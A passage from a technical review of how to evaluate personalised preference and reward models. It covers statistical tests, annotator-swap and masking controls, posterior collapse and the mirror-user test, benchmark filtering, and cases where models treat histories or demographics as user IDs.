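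The remedy is to train several models, run the swap on each and treat the training run as another source of variation. Romanova and colleagues used a bootstrap that drew training runs at random and then users within each run. With only three runs, there are just ten possible combinations of runs to draw, so the bootstrap estimates the variation between runs poorly. They therefore also computed intervals from the three runs' averages using the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample. For one difference of 0.9 points, the bootstrap interval (0.1 to 1.8) excluded zero, but the t-interval (−0.3 to 2.1) included it.

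Seeds matter even more when measuring gain, because the comparison is between two trained models, one with the feature and one without it. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences between them were more common than chance would predict on one benchmark and less common on another. A significant difference between two single training runs could therefore come from the seed rather than the feature.

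### Correcting for many tests

An evaluator who tests 20 irrelevant features at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, keeps that chance at or below 5% but makes real effects harder to detect. Two less strict methods begin by sorting the p-values from lowest to highest.

Holm's method, from 1979, compares the lowest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, from 1995, ranks the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as significant. It limits the expected share of false positives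 among the significant results to 5%.

If four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, then at a threshold of 0.05 only the first is significant under Bonferroni, the first two under Holm, and all four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is the better choice when a single false claim would do serious harm, such as a claim that a model depends on the annotator's nationality. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for screening many features before a closer study. Basu and Chakraborty used it for 330 tests, one for each combination of model, field and type of swap.

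The correction has to include every test the evaluator ran, even those left out of the final report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbouring models, but any two models could be compared, which makes 36 possible comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant. Only total scores were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. A paired test might have found some of the three gaps significant.

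### How many pairs a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent items needed. Applied to a swap test with 80% power and a significance level of 0.05, it becomes approximately

n = 7.85 × (f − δ²) / δ²,

where f is the share of pairs that flip and δ is the change in accuracy. If 9% of pairs flip, detecting a change of 3 points takes about 780 pairs, and detecting a change of 1 point takes about 7,100. With 20 pairs per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, both numbers increase by a factor of 2.9.

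Comparing two different models usually takes more pairs than comparing one model's verdicts before and after a swap. Wang found that the variance of the difference between two language models' scores is often close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is 0.21. In the swap example the variance is only 0.09, because most of the frozen model's verdicts stay the same after the swap.

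When the number of pairs is fixed, the evaluator can instead report the smallest effect the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the McNemar example this is 2.6 points, or 4.5 points after allowing for repeated annotators. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many pairs. With 30 questions in six versions each, Kaplan could detect changes as small as about 3 points in a model that gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. In models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points.

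Rough power estimates can be far too optimistic. Basu and Chakraborty report that 50 cases give 80% power to distinguish a flip rate of 10% from their 5% baseline. But an exact binomial test on 50 cases is significant only with at least 6 flips, and a true rate of 10% produces that many only 38% of the time. Power approaches 80% only once the true flip rate reaches about 15%.

### Testing for no dependence

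A non-significant result does not show that a model ignores a feature, because the test may have been too small to detect the effect. To claim that there is no meaningful dependence, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses the largest effect that would be unimportant, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at the 5% level.

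In the example with 45 flips each way, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy is −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the swap passes an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points if the pairs are independent. If repeated annotators make the variance 2.9 times as high, the interval widens to −2.7 to +2.7 points and the swap fails. A pass would show only that accuracy changed by less than 2 points, not that the verdicts stayed the same, since 9% of them flipped.

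The evaluator should set the limit before seeing the results, so that it can't be chosen to fit them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) set its limit in advance at 0.3 points on a judge's rating scale, and reported that compressing two language models to 4 bits per weight made no difference of that size in any subject tested. Kaplan used limits of 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points in the later study, but acknowledges that he did not set them before measuring.

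Flip rates cannot be negative, so they need an upper limit rather than a range around zero. The whole confidence interval must fall below that limit, not just the observed rate. If 4 of 100 independent pairs flip, the true rate could be as high as 9% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* applies this rule to its own null test. The judge gpt-oss did not pass, although its observed failure rate was below 5%, because the data could not rule out a true rate above 5%. Even when no pairs flip, an evaluator needs at least 59 independent pairs to conclude that the true flip rate is below 5%, and about 300 to conclude that it is below 1%.

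## Swapping the annotator in a personalised preference model

A personalised preference model receives information about the annotator along with the prompt and the responses. To test whether its judgements depend on that information, an evaluator replaces it with another annotator's and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting the first annotator's choices. Romanova and colleagues call this a wrong-user control. They point out that benchmark scores don't test for this dependence, because a model can score well by learning what most people prefer, even if it ignores the information about the annotator.

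### Ways of telling a model who is judging

What the evaluator has to swap depends on how the model learns who the annotator is.

| Form of identity | What the model receives | What the evaluator swaps |
|---|---|---|
| ID token | A symbol in the input, such as "annotator 417" | The symbol |
| Learned embedding | A list of numbers fitted to the annotator during training | The whole list |
| Written persona | A description of the annotator's tastes | The finished description |
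| Past choices in the prompt | Earlier prompts and responses, with the annotator's choices | The whole history, keeping each choice with its pair |
| Per-user weights | Weights fitted to the annotator | Every weight specific to the annotator |
| Inferred latent vector | Numbers that an encoder computes from past choices | The choices the encoder reads, or the resulting vector |

An ID token or a learned embedding exists only for people in the training data, while a persona, a history or an inferred vector can describe someone new. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess the reasons for a person's choices, keep the guesses that help it predict other choices by the same person, and write a persona from them. The full method also puts some of the person's past choices in the prompt,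 so swapping the annotator requires replacing both the persona and those choices.

A personalised preference model can represent each user with only a few weights. PAL, for example, learns a few typical sets of preferences, or prototypes, and represents each person as a weighted mixture of them. Suppose one prototype prefers response A by a margin of 2 and another prefers response B by a margin of 1. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, her margin in favour of A is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. With Ben's weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the margin is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so replacing Ana's two weights with Ben's changes the predicted preference from A to B.

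PRIME, a personalised language model, represents each user with both a text profile and a set of extra model weights, and its developers replaced both in their test. If they had swapped only the text, the weights would still have encoded the original user's identity.

### Drawing a derangement

A random shuffle of the annotators leaves an average of one person with their own identity, however many annotators there are. With five annotators, that is a fifth of them. A derangement, which is a shuffle where nobody keeps their own identity or history, avoids this problem. About 37% of random shuffles of four or more people are derangements, so an evaluator can reshuffle until one turns up.

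1. Score every test pair with the identity of the annotator who judged it, and record whether the model predicts that annotator's choice.
2. Draw a derangement, which assigns each annotator a different person as a donor.
3. Score the same pairs with the donors' identities. Keep the prompts, the responses and the original annotators' choices fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with, for example, 20 derangements, and average each pair's correctness over them.
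5. Subtract this average from the pair's correctness in step 1, and run a paired test on the differences that treats each annotator's pairs as a group.

Each derangement uses every identity exactly once, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from one odd identity being drawn many times. The evaluator needs several derangements because a single one compares each annotator with only one other person, who may share their tastes. If several people judged the same pairs, the evaluator has to keep the test pairs out of the donors' histories as well as the annotators' own.

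Evaluators can also vary how much the replacement differs from the original. *Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of user profiles for language models, replaced single records with similar ones from other users, then with records from random users, and finally replaced whole profiles. It cautions that even swapping in similar records does not isolate a causal effect of identity, since another person's record also differs in content.

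### Three annotators who disagree

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same four pairs of recipes. One model has learned their tastes perfectly and uses their names to predict each person's choices. Another ignores the names and always predicts the majority's choice.

| Recipe pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Correct with own names | Correct with swapped names | Correct when ignoring names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
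| 1 | A | A | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B | B | B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | B | B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **12** | **8** | **10** |

Three people have only two derangements, and both give the same totals. On pair 3, for example, the model might be given Ben's name for Ana, Cleo's for Ben and Ana's for Cleo. It then predicts A for Ana, which is right, but B for Ben and A for Cleo, which are both wrong. Over all four pairs, the swap lowers the first model's accuracy from 100% to 67%, while the second model's stays at 83%.

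The first two pairs contribute nothing to this difference. All three people make the same choice on them, so a model that uses the names correctly makes the same predictions as one that ignores the names. A flip on one of these pairs would show that a model is sensitive to the name, but it would be a mistake. Pairs with full agreement also dilute the result. If only 10% of the pairs in a test set divided the annotators, the perfect model's drop of 67 points on those pairs would shrink to 6.7 points overall.

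### Swapping and masking

An evaluator can mask the identity instead of swapping it, either by deleting the name or history or by replacing the latent vector with the average over all users. Masking measures how much better the model predicts with information about the person than with information about the population alone. Swapping gives the model wrong information, which can worsen its predictions more than masking does.

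Suppose 80% of people choose response A and 20% choose B, and a model predicts every person's choice correctly when given their identity. With the identity masked, it can predict A for everyone and be right 80% of the time. With a random donor's identity, it is right when the donor and the annotator agree, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The swap therefore lowers accuracy by 32 points and the mask by only 20. If people are evenly divided, both lower it by 50 points.

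Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, ran both the swap and mask tests on a model that infers a latent vector from a person's survey answers and then scores the possible answers to other questions. For the swap, they shuffled the test users' vectors so that no one kept their own. For the mask, they replaced each vector with the average vector on Food2D, a dataset of simulated food preferences, and with a vector of zeros on the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey test covered 73,288 answers from 848 people in the US and UK.

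| Data | Own vector | Masked | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| World Values Survey | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |

On the survey, where many questions have a clear majority answer, swapping the annotator caused a drop of 8.7 points and masking the annotator caused a drop of 6.2. The 6.2-point drop is the better estimate of how much knowing the person helps. On Food2D, where the masked model was at chance, the two tests gave similar drops.

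Masking can also give an unreliable baseline, because a model may never have seen an empty history or a vector of zeros in training. For LoRe, another method in the study, accuracy on the survey's more divisive questions was 54.9% with the identity masked and 57.0% with a stranger's identity. The masked model was presumably not using everything it had learned about the population.

A larger drop after a swap does not mean that a model predicts better, either. Xu and colleagues also used their latent vector to steer a language model's answers, and compared this with putting the same person's answers in the prompt. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs, steering was 63.3% accurate and prompting was 62.9% accurate. Swapping the person lowered accuracy by 5.3 points with steering but only 2.6 points with prompting.

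### How a model can ignore the annotator

A model may receive an annotator's past choices and make no use of them. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder reads a person's choices and outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each number in a latent vector z. A decoder then scores responses using the prompt, the response and a random sample of z. For each test of a preference pair, training maximises

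ln σ(margin given z) − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of a penalty. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard normal distribution. For each number in the vector it equals

½ (μ² + s² − ln s² − 1),

which is zero when μ is 0 and s² is 1. A mean of 2 with a variance of 1 costs 2β, so it lowers the overall loss only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's encoder often gives everyone nearly the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. They suggest two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so z carries little useful information early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder can also predict many choices from the full prompt and response without z. Once z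 no longer improves the predictions, the penalty pulls the encoder's output towards the standard normal distribution for everyone, and swapping one annotator's vector for another's has no effect.

### The mirror-user test

Kim and Kim test for collapse by inventing an annotator with the opposite preferences:

1. Take one person's past choices, and compute μ and ln s² with the encoder.
2. Swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, leaving the texts unchanged.
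3. Run the encoder on the reversed choices.
4. Compare the two sets of means and log-variances, for example by their root-mean-square difference.

If both differences are close to zero, the encoder's output barely depends on what the person chose. In a run that had collapsed, both differences shrank to zero during training. In a run that had not collapsed, the mirror user's means became approximately the negatives of the original means, while the log-variances stayed about the same.

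Near-equality is strong evidence of collapse, because reversing every choice is the largest change possible without changing the texts. A clear difference is weaker evidence of useful personalisation, because the decoder might still ignore the vector, and a mirror user rejects the responses that everyone else prefers, which few real annotators would do. To check whether the decoder used the vector, Kim and Kim replaced z with random noise and measured how much the log-probability of the correct choice changed. The change stayed negligible for VPL throughout training.

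Kim and Kim trained models on three datasets with simulated users. In Pets, each response describes a bird, dog, cat or rabbit. The two types of user agree that the bird is best and the rabbit worst, but disagree about dogs and cats. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 contain varied prompts and responses that GPT-4 had rated for several qualities. Each simulated user chooses by a single quality, which is helpfulness or honesty in UF-P-2 and can also be instruction-following or truthfulness in UF-P-4. The table gives accuracies for models based on Llama-3.1-8B. SPL is Kim and Kim's own method.

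| Model | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no user information | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

On UF-P-4, VPL collapsed at all three penalty strengths Kim and Kim tried and was no more accurate than a model without user information. Weakening the penalty does not reliably prevent collapse, since on UF-P-2 the encoder collapsed at the weakest setting but not at the middle one. On Pets, the mirror-user test showed a collapse with this language model, yet VPL was 15 points more accurate than the model without user information. The collapse may have been incomplete in the runs used for the table.

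The results on UF-P-2 show that a latent vector can vary across users without improving accuracy. Kim and Kim count a dimension of the vector as active if its mean varies noticeably across test users. In VPL, 91% of the dimensions were active, but accuracy was almost identical to that of the model without user information. The encoder may have recorded which texts each user had seen rather than which ones they chose. The mirror-user test can detect this because it changes the choices and keeps the texts.

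SPL uses the mirror user during training as well. It adds a loss that pushes the two sets of means towards opposite directions and the log-variances towards the same direction:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + ½ η (1 − cos(ln s², ln s′²)),

where the primes mark the mirror user, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η sets the weight of the second part. SPL also passes z through a series of transformations that allow more complex distributions than a normal one. These transformations treat the information that reverses for the mirror user separately from the information that stays the same. Finally, the decoder uses z to rescale and shift its representation of each response.

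On UF-P-4, the new loss alone left the encoder collapsed, with an accuracy of 57.2%. Accuracy was 59.1% with the transformations alone and 62.1% with both. The transformations and the new decoder also reached 62.1% without the loss, so the loss was not essential, although the transformations also rely on the mirror user. In tests with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SPL's advantage over the model without user information shrank to 1.2 points when each user had only two to four past choices.

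A model trained with the mirror-user loss will tend to pass the mirror-user test whether or not its predictions improve, so evidence that it uses the annotator's preferences has to come from its accuracy and from swaps between real annotators. Xu and colleagues used this loss to prevent collapse and also ran such swaps.

### PersonalRewardBench and its filters

Two benchmarks with similar names test personalised reward models. Ryan and colleagues built one of them, PersonalRewardBench, from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, then used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which reasonable people might disagree. Finally, they had five language models judge each pair in both orders and removed the pairs on which all five agreed. This left 1,338 pairs from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM participants.

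The table shows their results with Llama-3.1-8B. The judge is the unmodified language model, and the reward model is a version of it trained on choices from the same dataset. User information means a SynthesizeMe persona and some of the person's past choices.

| Model | User information | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | None | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge | Persona and past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
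| Trained reward model | None | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained reward model | Persona and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

User information helped the judge but made no clear difference to the trained reward model, whose margins of error were about 5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. The reward model without user information also beat three personalised methods, including VPL and PAL, which scored between 54% and 58%. The reward model had an advantage in that comparison because it was trained on the much larger unfiltered datasets.

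The judge's gain does not show that it learned about individuals, because examples of past choices can also teach a judge what people on Chatbot Arena generally like. A stranger's choices might have helped almost as much, and only a swap can separate the two explanations. Ryan and colleagues ran a related check on PRISM by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched what a participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched their own participant 56% of the time and a random participant about 47% of the time. Swapping personas this generic would often change little.

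A newer model, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gained more from user information. It is a language model trained to infer a persona and scoring criteria from a user's history before rating the responses. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for the team's own reward model without user information.

They also ran a test that resembles an annotator swap, in which the model scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users. Accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The model therefore depends on the individual's own history, at least on PRISM, where the drop of 7.7 points was many times the standard error. A derangement would probably have produced a larger drop, because it assigns each user a random donor rather than a similar one.

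Filtering for contested pairs makes such effects easier to see because it removes pairs that a model can rank correctly without knowing the user. This is one reason the judges without user information scored so close to 50%. The filter also makes some comparisons between models unfair. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five filtering judges, so the filter removed many of the pairs it would have ranked correctly, and its score of 57% on Chatbot Arena understates how well it does on ordinary pairs.

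However, the filter measures disagreement among language models, not people. Five models may disagree because the choice is a matter of taste, or because the two responses are equally good and the user picked one at random. In the second case, no information about the user can help predict the choice. PRISM cannot distinguish the two cases because only one person judged each prompt.

When many people answer the same questions, the evaluator can select contested ones directly. Xu and colleagues did this on the World Values Survey, using answers from people in the training set so the selection did not depend on the test answers. A question with two options counted as contested if less than about 71% of people gave the more common answer. Contested questions supplied 46% of the test answers. Swapping the respondent lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on these questions and 8.7 points overall, which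 implies a drop of about 2.4 points on the rest.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses newly generated responses instead of filtering existing ones. Its 2,830 questions come from different users, and each has a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash generated a chosen response written to cover those points and a rejected response written to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's wishes from 1 to 5, and the averages were about 4.9 for the chosen responses and 1.5 for the rejected ones.

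Without information about the user, the best model, also Gemini-3-Flash, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject area. With the user's profile and the list of points, it was right on 98% to 99%. The relevant baseline for personalisation on this benchmark is therefore around 75% rather than 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the overlap between what individual users want and what makes an answer good in general. The rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful in general, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words, were right on 61% to 65% of pairs.

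In practice, a model has to infer a user's wishes from their past questions. Adding these questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate, probably because their training data contained no such input. When a separate model first turned the questions into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without a profile.

Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a profile and tested each in three subject areas. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons for models based on Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 5 of 15 for those based on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the models "without" a profile still had user information. The Bradley–Terry model received profile-style context in both conditions, and the profile condition added a summary of the user's persona. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points with the larger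 language model and fell by 1 to 3 with the smaller. These changes measure the effect of adding the summary to information the model already had.

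## What a drop after an annotator swap shows

If a personalised preference model predicts Ana's choices worse when it receives Ben's history, the model is sensitive to the history. It is tempting to conclude that it has learned Ana's preferences, but there are at least four other explanations:

- Ben's history may cover different topics from the ones Ana asks about.
- The model may recognise Ana from a demographic profile that fits nobody else, without having learned anything about people like her.
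- It may have memorised how Ana chose in the training data, which is no help with new people.
- It may do badly on any input unlike the input it saw in training.

Most of the detailed evidence on these explanations comes from other tasks, such as classifying news articles or predicting ratings. The methods apply to preference models more readily than the numerical results.

### Separating gain from harm

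Romanova and colleagues ran the fullest set of tests, but on news categorisation rather than preference prediction. A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, assigned each article to one of 15 categories, using six articles from the user's profile as a history. A small trained network compressed this history into eight vectors, which the language model took as input. The test covered 1,605 articles from 323 users, and the table averages three training runs.

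| History at test time | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Composite, matched on category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite, matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| Masked | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None, with a separate model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

Swapping in a random user's history cost 10.1 points, but the user's own history gained only 2.3 points over a model trained without histories. The drop after a swap is the sum of two parts:

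own − swapped = (own − trained without) + (trained without − swapped).

The first part is the gain from the history, and the second is the harm from a wrong history. Here the harm was 7.9 points, or 78% of the drop.

Even a perfect personalised model normally shows some harm. In the earlier example where 80% of people choose response A, the 32-point drop combines a 20-point gain over always predicting A with a 12-point harm. A large harm is therefore not a fault in itself, but it should not count as a benefit of personalisation.

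Masking the history also overstated the gain. The drop was 4.8 points, about twice the real gain, because the model had learned to rely on a history and did worse without one than a model trained without histories.

Unfamiliar input can have much more extreme effects. When Romanova and colleagues gave histories to one of the models trained without them, it ran category names together and produced no valid answers, even with the user's own history. In the main tests, at least 99.6% of answers were valid in every condition, so unreadable output does not explain the 10.1 points. The same check is useful for preference models, because even the right user's past questions made standard reward models less accurate in tests by Ma and colleagues.

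### Changed topics

To measure how much of the drop came from topics, Romanova and colleagues replaced each article in the history with the name of its category. Accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own category names and 68.0% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the gap for full histories. But even with the user's own category names, accuracy was 0.4 points lower than that of the model trained without histories. Category names could thus produce most of the sensitivity to the swap without any gain in accuracy, although a model trained on category names might have used them better.

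The user's own history helped mainly when it contained the right answer. Compared with masking the history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points on the 850 articles whose category appeared in it and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the other 755. The model was not simply picking the most common category in the history, since that rule scores 43.6%, below the 47.6% from always picking the most common category overall.

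A fairer swap uses a donor with similar content. The similar-user test used the derangement (a reassignment in which no user keeps their own history) that maximized the total similarity between users' histories and their donors'. Composite histories instead combined six articles from several other users. These were picked one at a time from the 400 articles closest to the user's own, each chosen to bring the composite's average as close as possible to that of the real history. A stricter version also required each article to have the same category as the one it replaced.

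As the match improved, the drop after the swap shrank from 10.1 points to 3.6, 1.2 and finally 0.9. The bootstrap interval for the 0.9-point drop excluded zero, but the t-interval included it. That drop could reflect personal preferences, or just that a real person's articles fit together better than six articles from different people.

Close matching can also hide real personalisation. If Ana and Ben both prefer metric recipes, a model that has learned this preference will make the same predictions with either history. A preference for certain topics may also be part of someone's taste, so matching on topic can hide it too. Graded controls therefore show which differences between histories a model responds to, but the smallest drop doesn't estimate how much the model has learned about the person.

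The choice of test items also matters. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, found that users' own histories worked better than shuffled or altered ones. But when the wrong options were products the user had also viewed, language models lost most of their advantage over a trained recommender. With random wrong options, a model can often find the right product by its general type. A preference test has the same weakness if one response in each pair is plainly off topic for the user.

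### Memorised users

The main news test used later articles from the same users, and all 323 of their profiles also appeared in the full training file. The model could therefore have used each history to identify the user and recall which categories went with it. To test this, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two halves, trained a model on each half, and tested each model on both. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when they replaced or masked the user's own history, with 95% intervals in brackets.

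| Replacement | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite, matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Masked history | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, swapping in a random user's history still lowered the score by 7.9 points, but their own histories were hardly better than a masked one. Testing on new people is therefore not enough if the only comparison is with a random user's history. The results suggest that much of the benefit came from having seen the users before, though the intervals are wide enough to include an advantage of up to 2.2 points over a similar user's history. The experiment also did not include a model trained without histories on each half, so it does not measure the gain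 for unseen users.

Another experiment shows how a history can work as an ID. Romanova and colleagues trained models with each user's history replaced by that of a similar user, the donor, who was always the same for that user. These models scored 78.9%, almost as high as the 79.4% for models trained with the users' own histories. When they were then given the users' own histories, their accuracy fell to 76.1%. By the usual reasoning, this drop would show that the models had learned the users' preferences from other people's histories. They may instead have learned to treat each donor's history as an ID for a particular user, or learned what kind of content to expect from donors. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

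In a small test on movie tagging, with one training run and 692 queries from unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's. It fell to 45.1% with the history masked. The model depended on having a history, but hardly on whose it was. On four other tasks from the same benchmark family, swapping in a random user's history changed results by no more than the variation between training runs.

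### Does the drop come from a few users?

An average drop of 10.1 points could mean that the swap has a modest effect for every user or a very large one for a few. The Gini coefficient can distinguish the two cases. It is 0 if the effect is the same size for everyone and close to 1 if almost all of it comes from one person. In the main news test it was 0.761, and a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect, which looks like strong personalisation for a small minority.

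However, each user had only about five test articles, so the estimates for individuals were mostly noise. Suppose the swap affects every user equally, turning a right answer into a wrong one on 15% of articles and a wrong answer into a right one on 5%. The true drop is then 10 points for each user. But a user with five articles has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that no answers change, while others will by chance lose two or three right answers and show a drop of 40 or 60 points.

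Romanova and colleagues compared the observed figure with two null distributions:

1. For no effect, they took each article's results with the user's own history and with the random one, and exchanged the two with a probability of one half. The Gini coefficient averaged 0.791.
2. For an equal effect on everyone, they pooled the results for all articles and drew each user's results from the pool, keeping the number of articles per user. The average was 0.758.

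The observed coefficient of 0.761 is what one would expect if the swap affected every user equally, and even a swap with no effect would have produced a higher one. The effects varied somewhat more across users than under the equal-effect null (a standard deviation of 32 points rather than 29), so there may be some real differences between users, but the data cannot show who benefits. Preference data have the same problem, because holding out a quarter of the median PRISM annotator's comparisons would leave about five for testing.

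### Demographic profiles that work as IDs

Swapping a demographic profile seems to avoid the problem of the model memorising individual annotators, since many people can share a profile. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict how individual annotators rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators. The model received the text either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the annotator's ID, or both.

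When the test set had new texts but the same annotators, demographics improved the predictions. Annotator IDs improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. When the test set had new annotators, demographics and IDs each gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone. An ID the model has never seen can't improve its predictions, but a real link between demographics and ratings should have carried over to new people.

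This is likely because some combinations of attributes belonged to only one annotator. In the politeness data, 24 annotators were white women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators with unique profiles to those with the most common ones. Demographics helped most for the unique profiles and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators. Swapping such a profile for another would lower accuracy even if the model had learned nothing about demographic groups.

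The researchers also mention that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that influence their ratings more strongly, so demographics might matter more for them. The lack of improvement on new annotators makes it doubtful that the model had learned such a pattern. But the evidence on demographics is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse than the text alone.

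This study is closer to preference modelling than the news test is, because its outcome is a personal judgement and its models have the kind of prediction head that reward models use. But its annotators, who were in the United States, rated single texts rather than choosing between two responses. For a preference model, the same check would measure the effect of a swap separately for annotators with unique profiles and those with shared ones. IDs can also carry other information, such as the recruitment wave in which an annotator joined Community Alignment.

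### Recognising annotators from their writing

A model may be able to identify the annotator even without an ID or a profile. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three language-understanding datasets in which annotators wrote part of the text. Adding the writer's ID raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The increase on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

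BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's texts it found with how often it was right when it named that writer, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA. It was below 0.5 on MNLI, where the top writers wrote a smaller share of the examples.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by people who had written none of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of new writers than on a random test set of the same size. To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers ran a second test on each of the five most productive writers in each dataset. They first kept all of the writer's questions for testing, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size constant. This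 raised accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA by 10 to 20 points. A few examples should make little difference if the questions are inherently hard, so the model had needed to see the writers' style. Accuracy on MNLI barely changed.

In preference data, annotators usually choose between responses they didn't write, but they may write the prompts, as in PRISM. If a model can identify an annotator from her prompts, a false ID has less effect on its predictions, so an ID swap may understate how much the model relies on her identity. The augmentation test applies directly to preference models. If a model does poorly on new annotators, a developer can add a few of their choices to the training data and see whether accuracy improves on their remaining choices.

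### Sensitivity without any gain

A model can depend heavily on having the right person's information even if that information doesn't improve its predictions. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from video recommenders. These systems combine several kinds of content information, such as a video's tags and music, and some give each user separate weights for each kind. The paper compares models that do this with one that uses the same weights for everyone. Both versions still learned which videos each user liked, so only the weights differed.

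On KuaiRand-27K, a dataset with 27,285 users, one method computed each user's weights from the same embedding it used to predict which videos the user would like. Swapping the weights between users with similar levels of activity lowered the share of video pairs ranked correctly by 4.64 points. But even with each user's own weights, the model was 0.69 points less accurate than the one with shared weights. Relative to shared weights, the gain from users' own weights was therefore -0.69 points, and the harm from swapped weights was 5.33 points.

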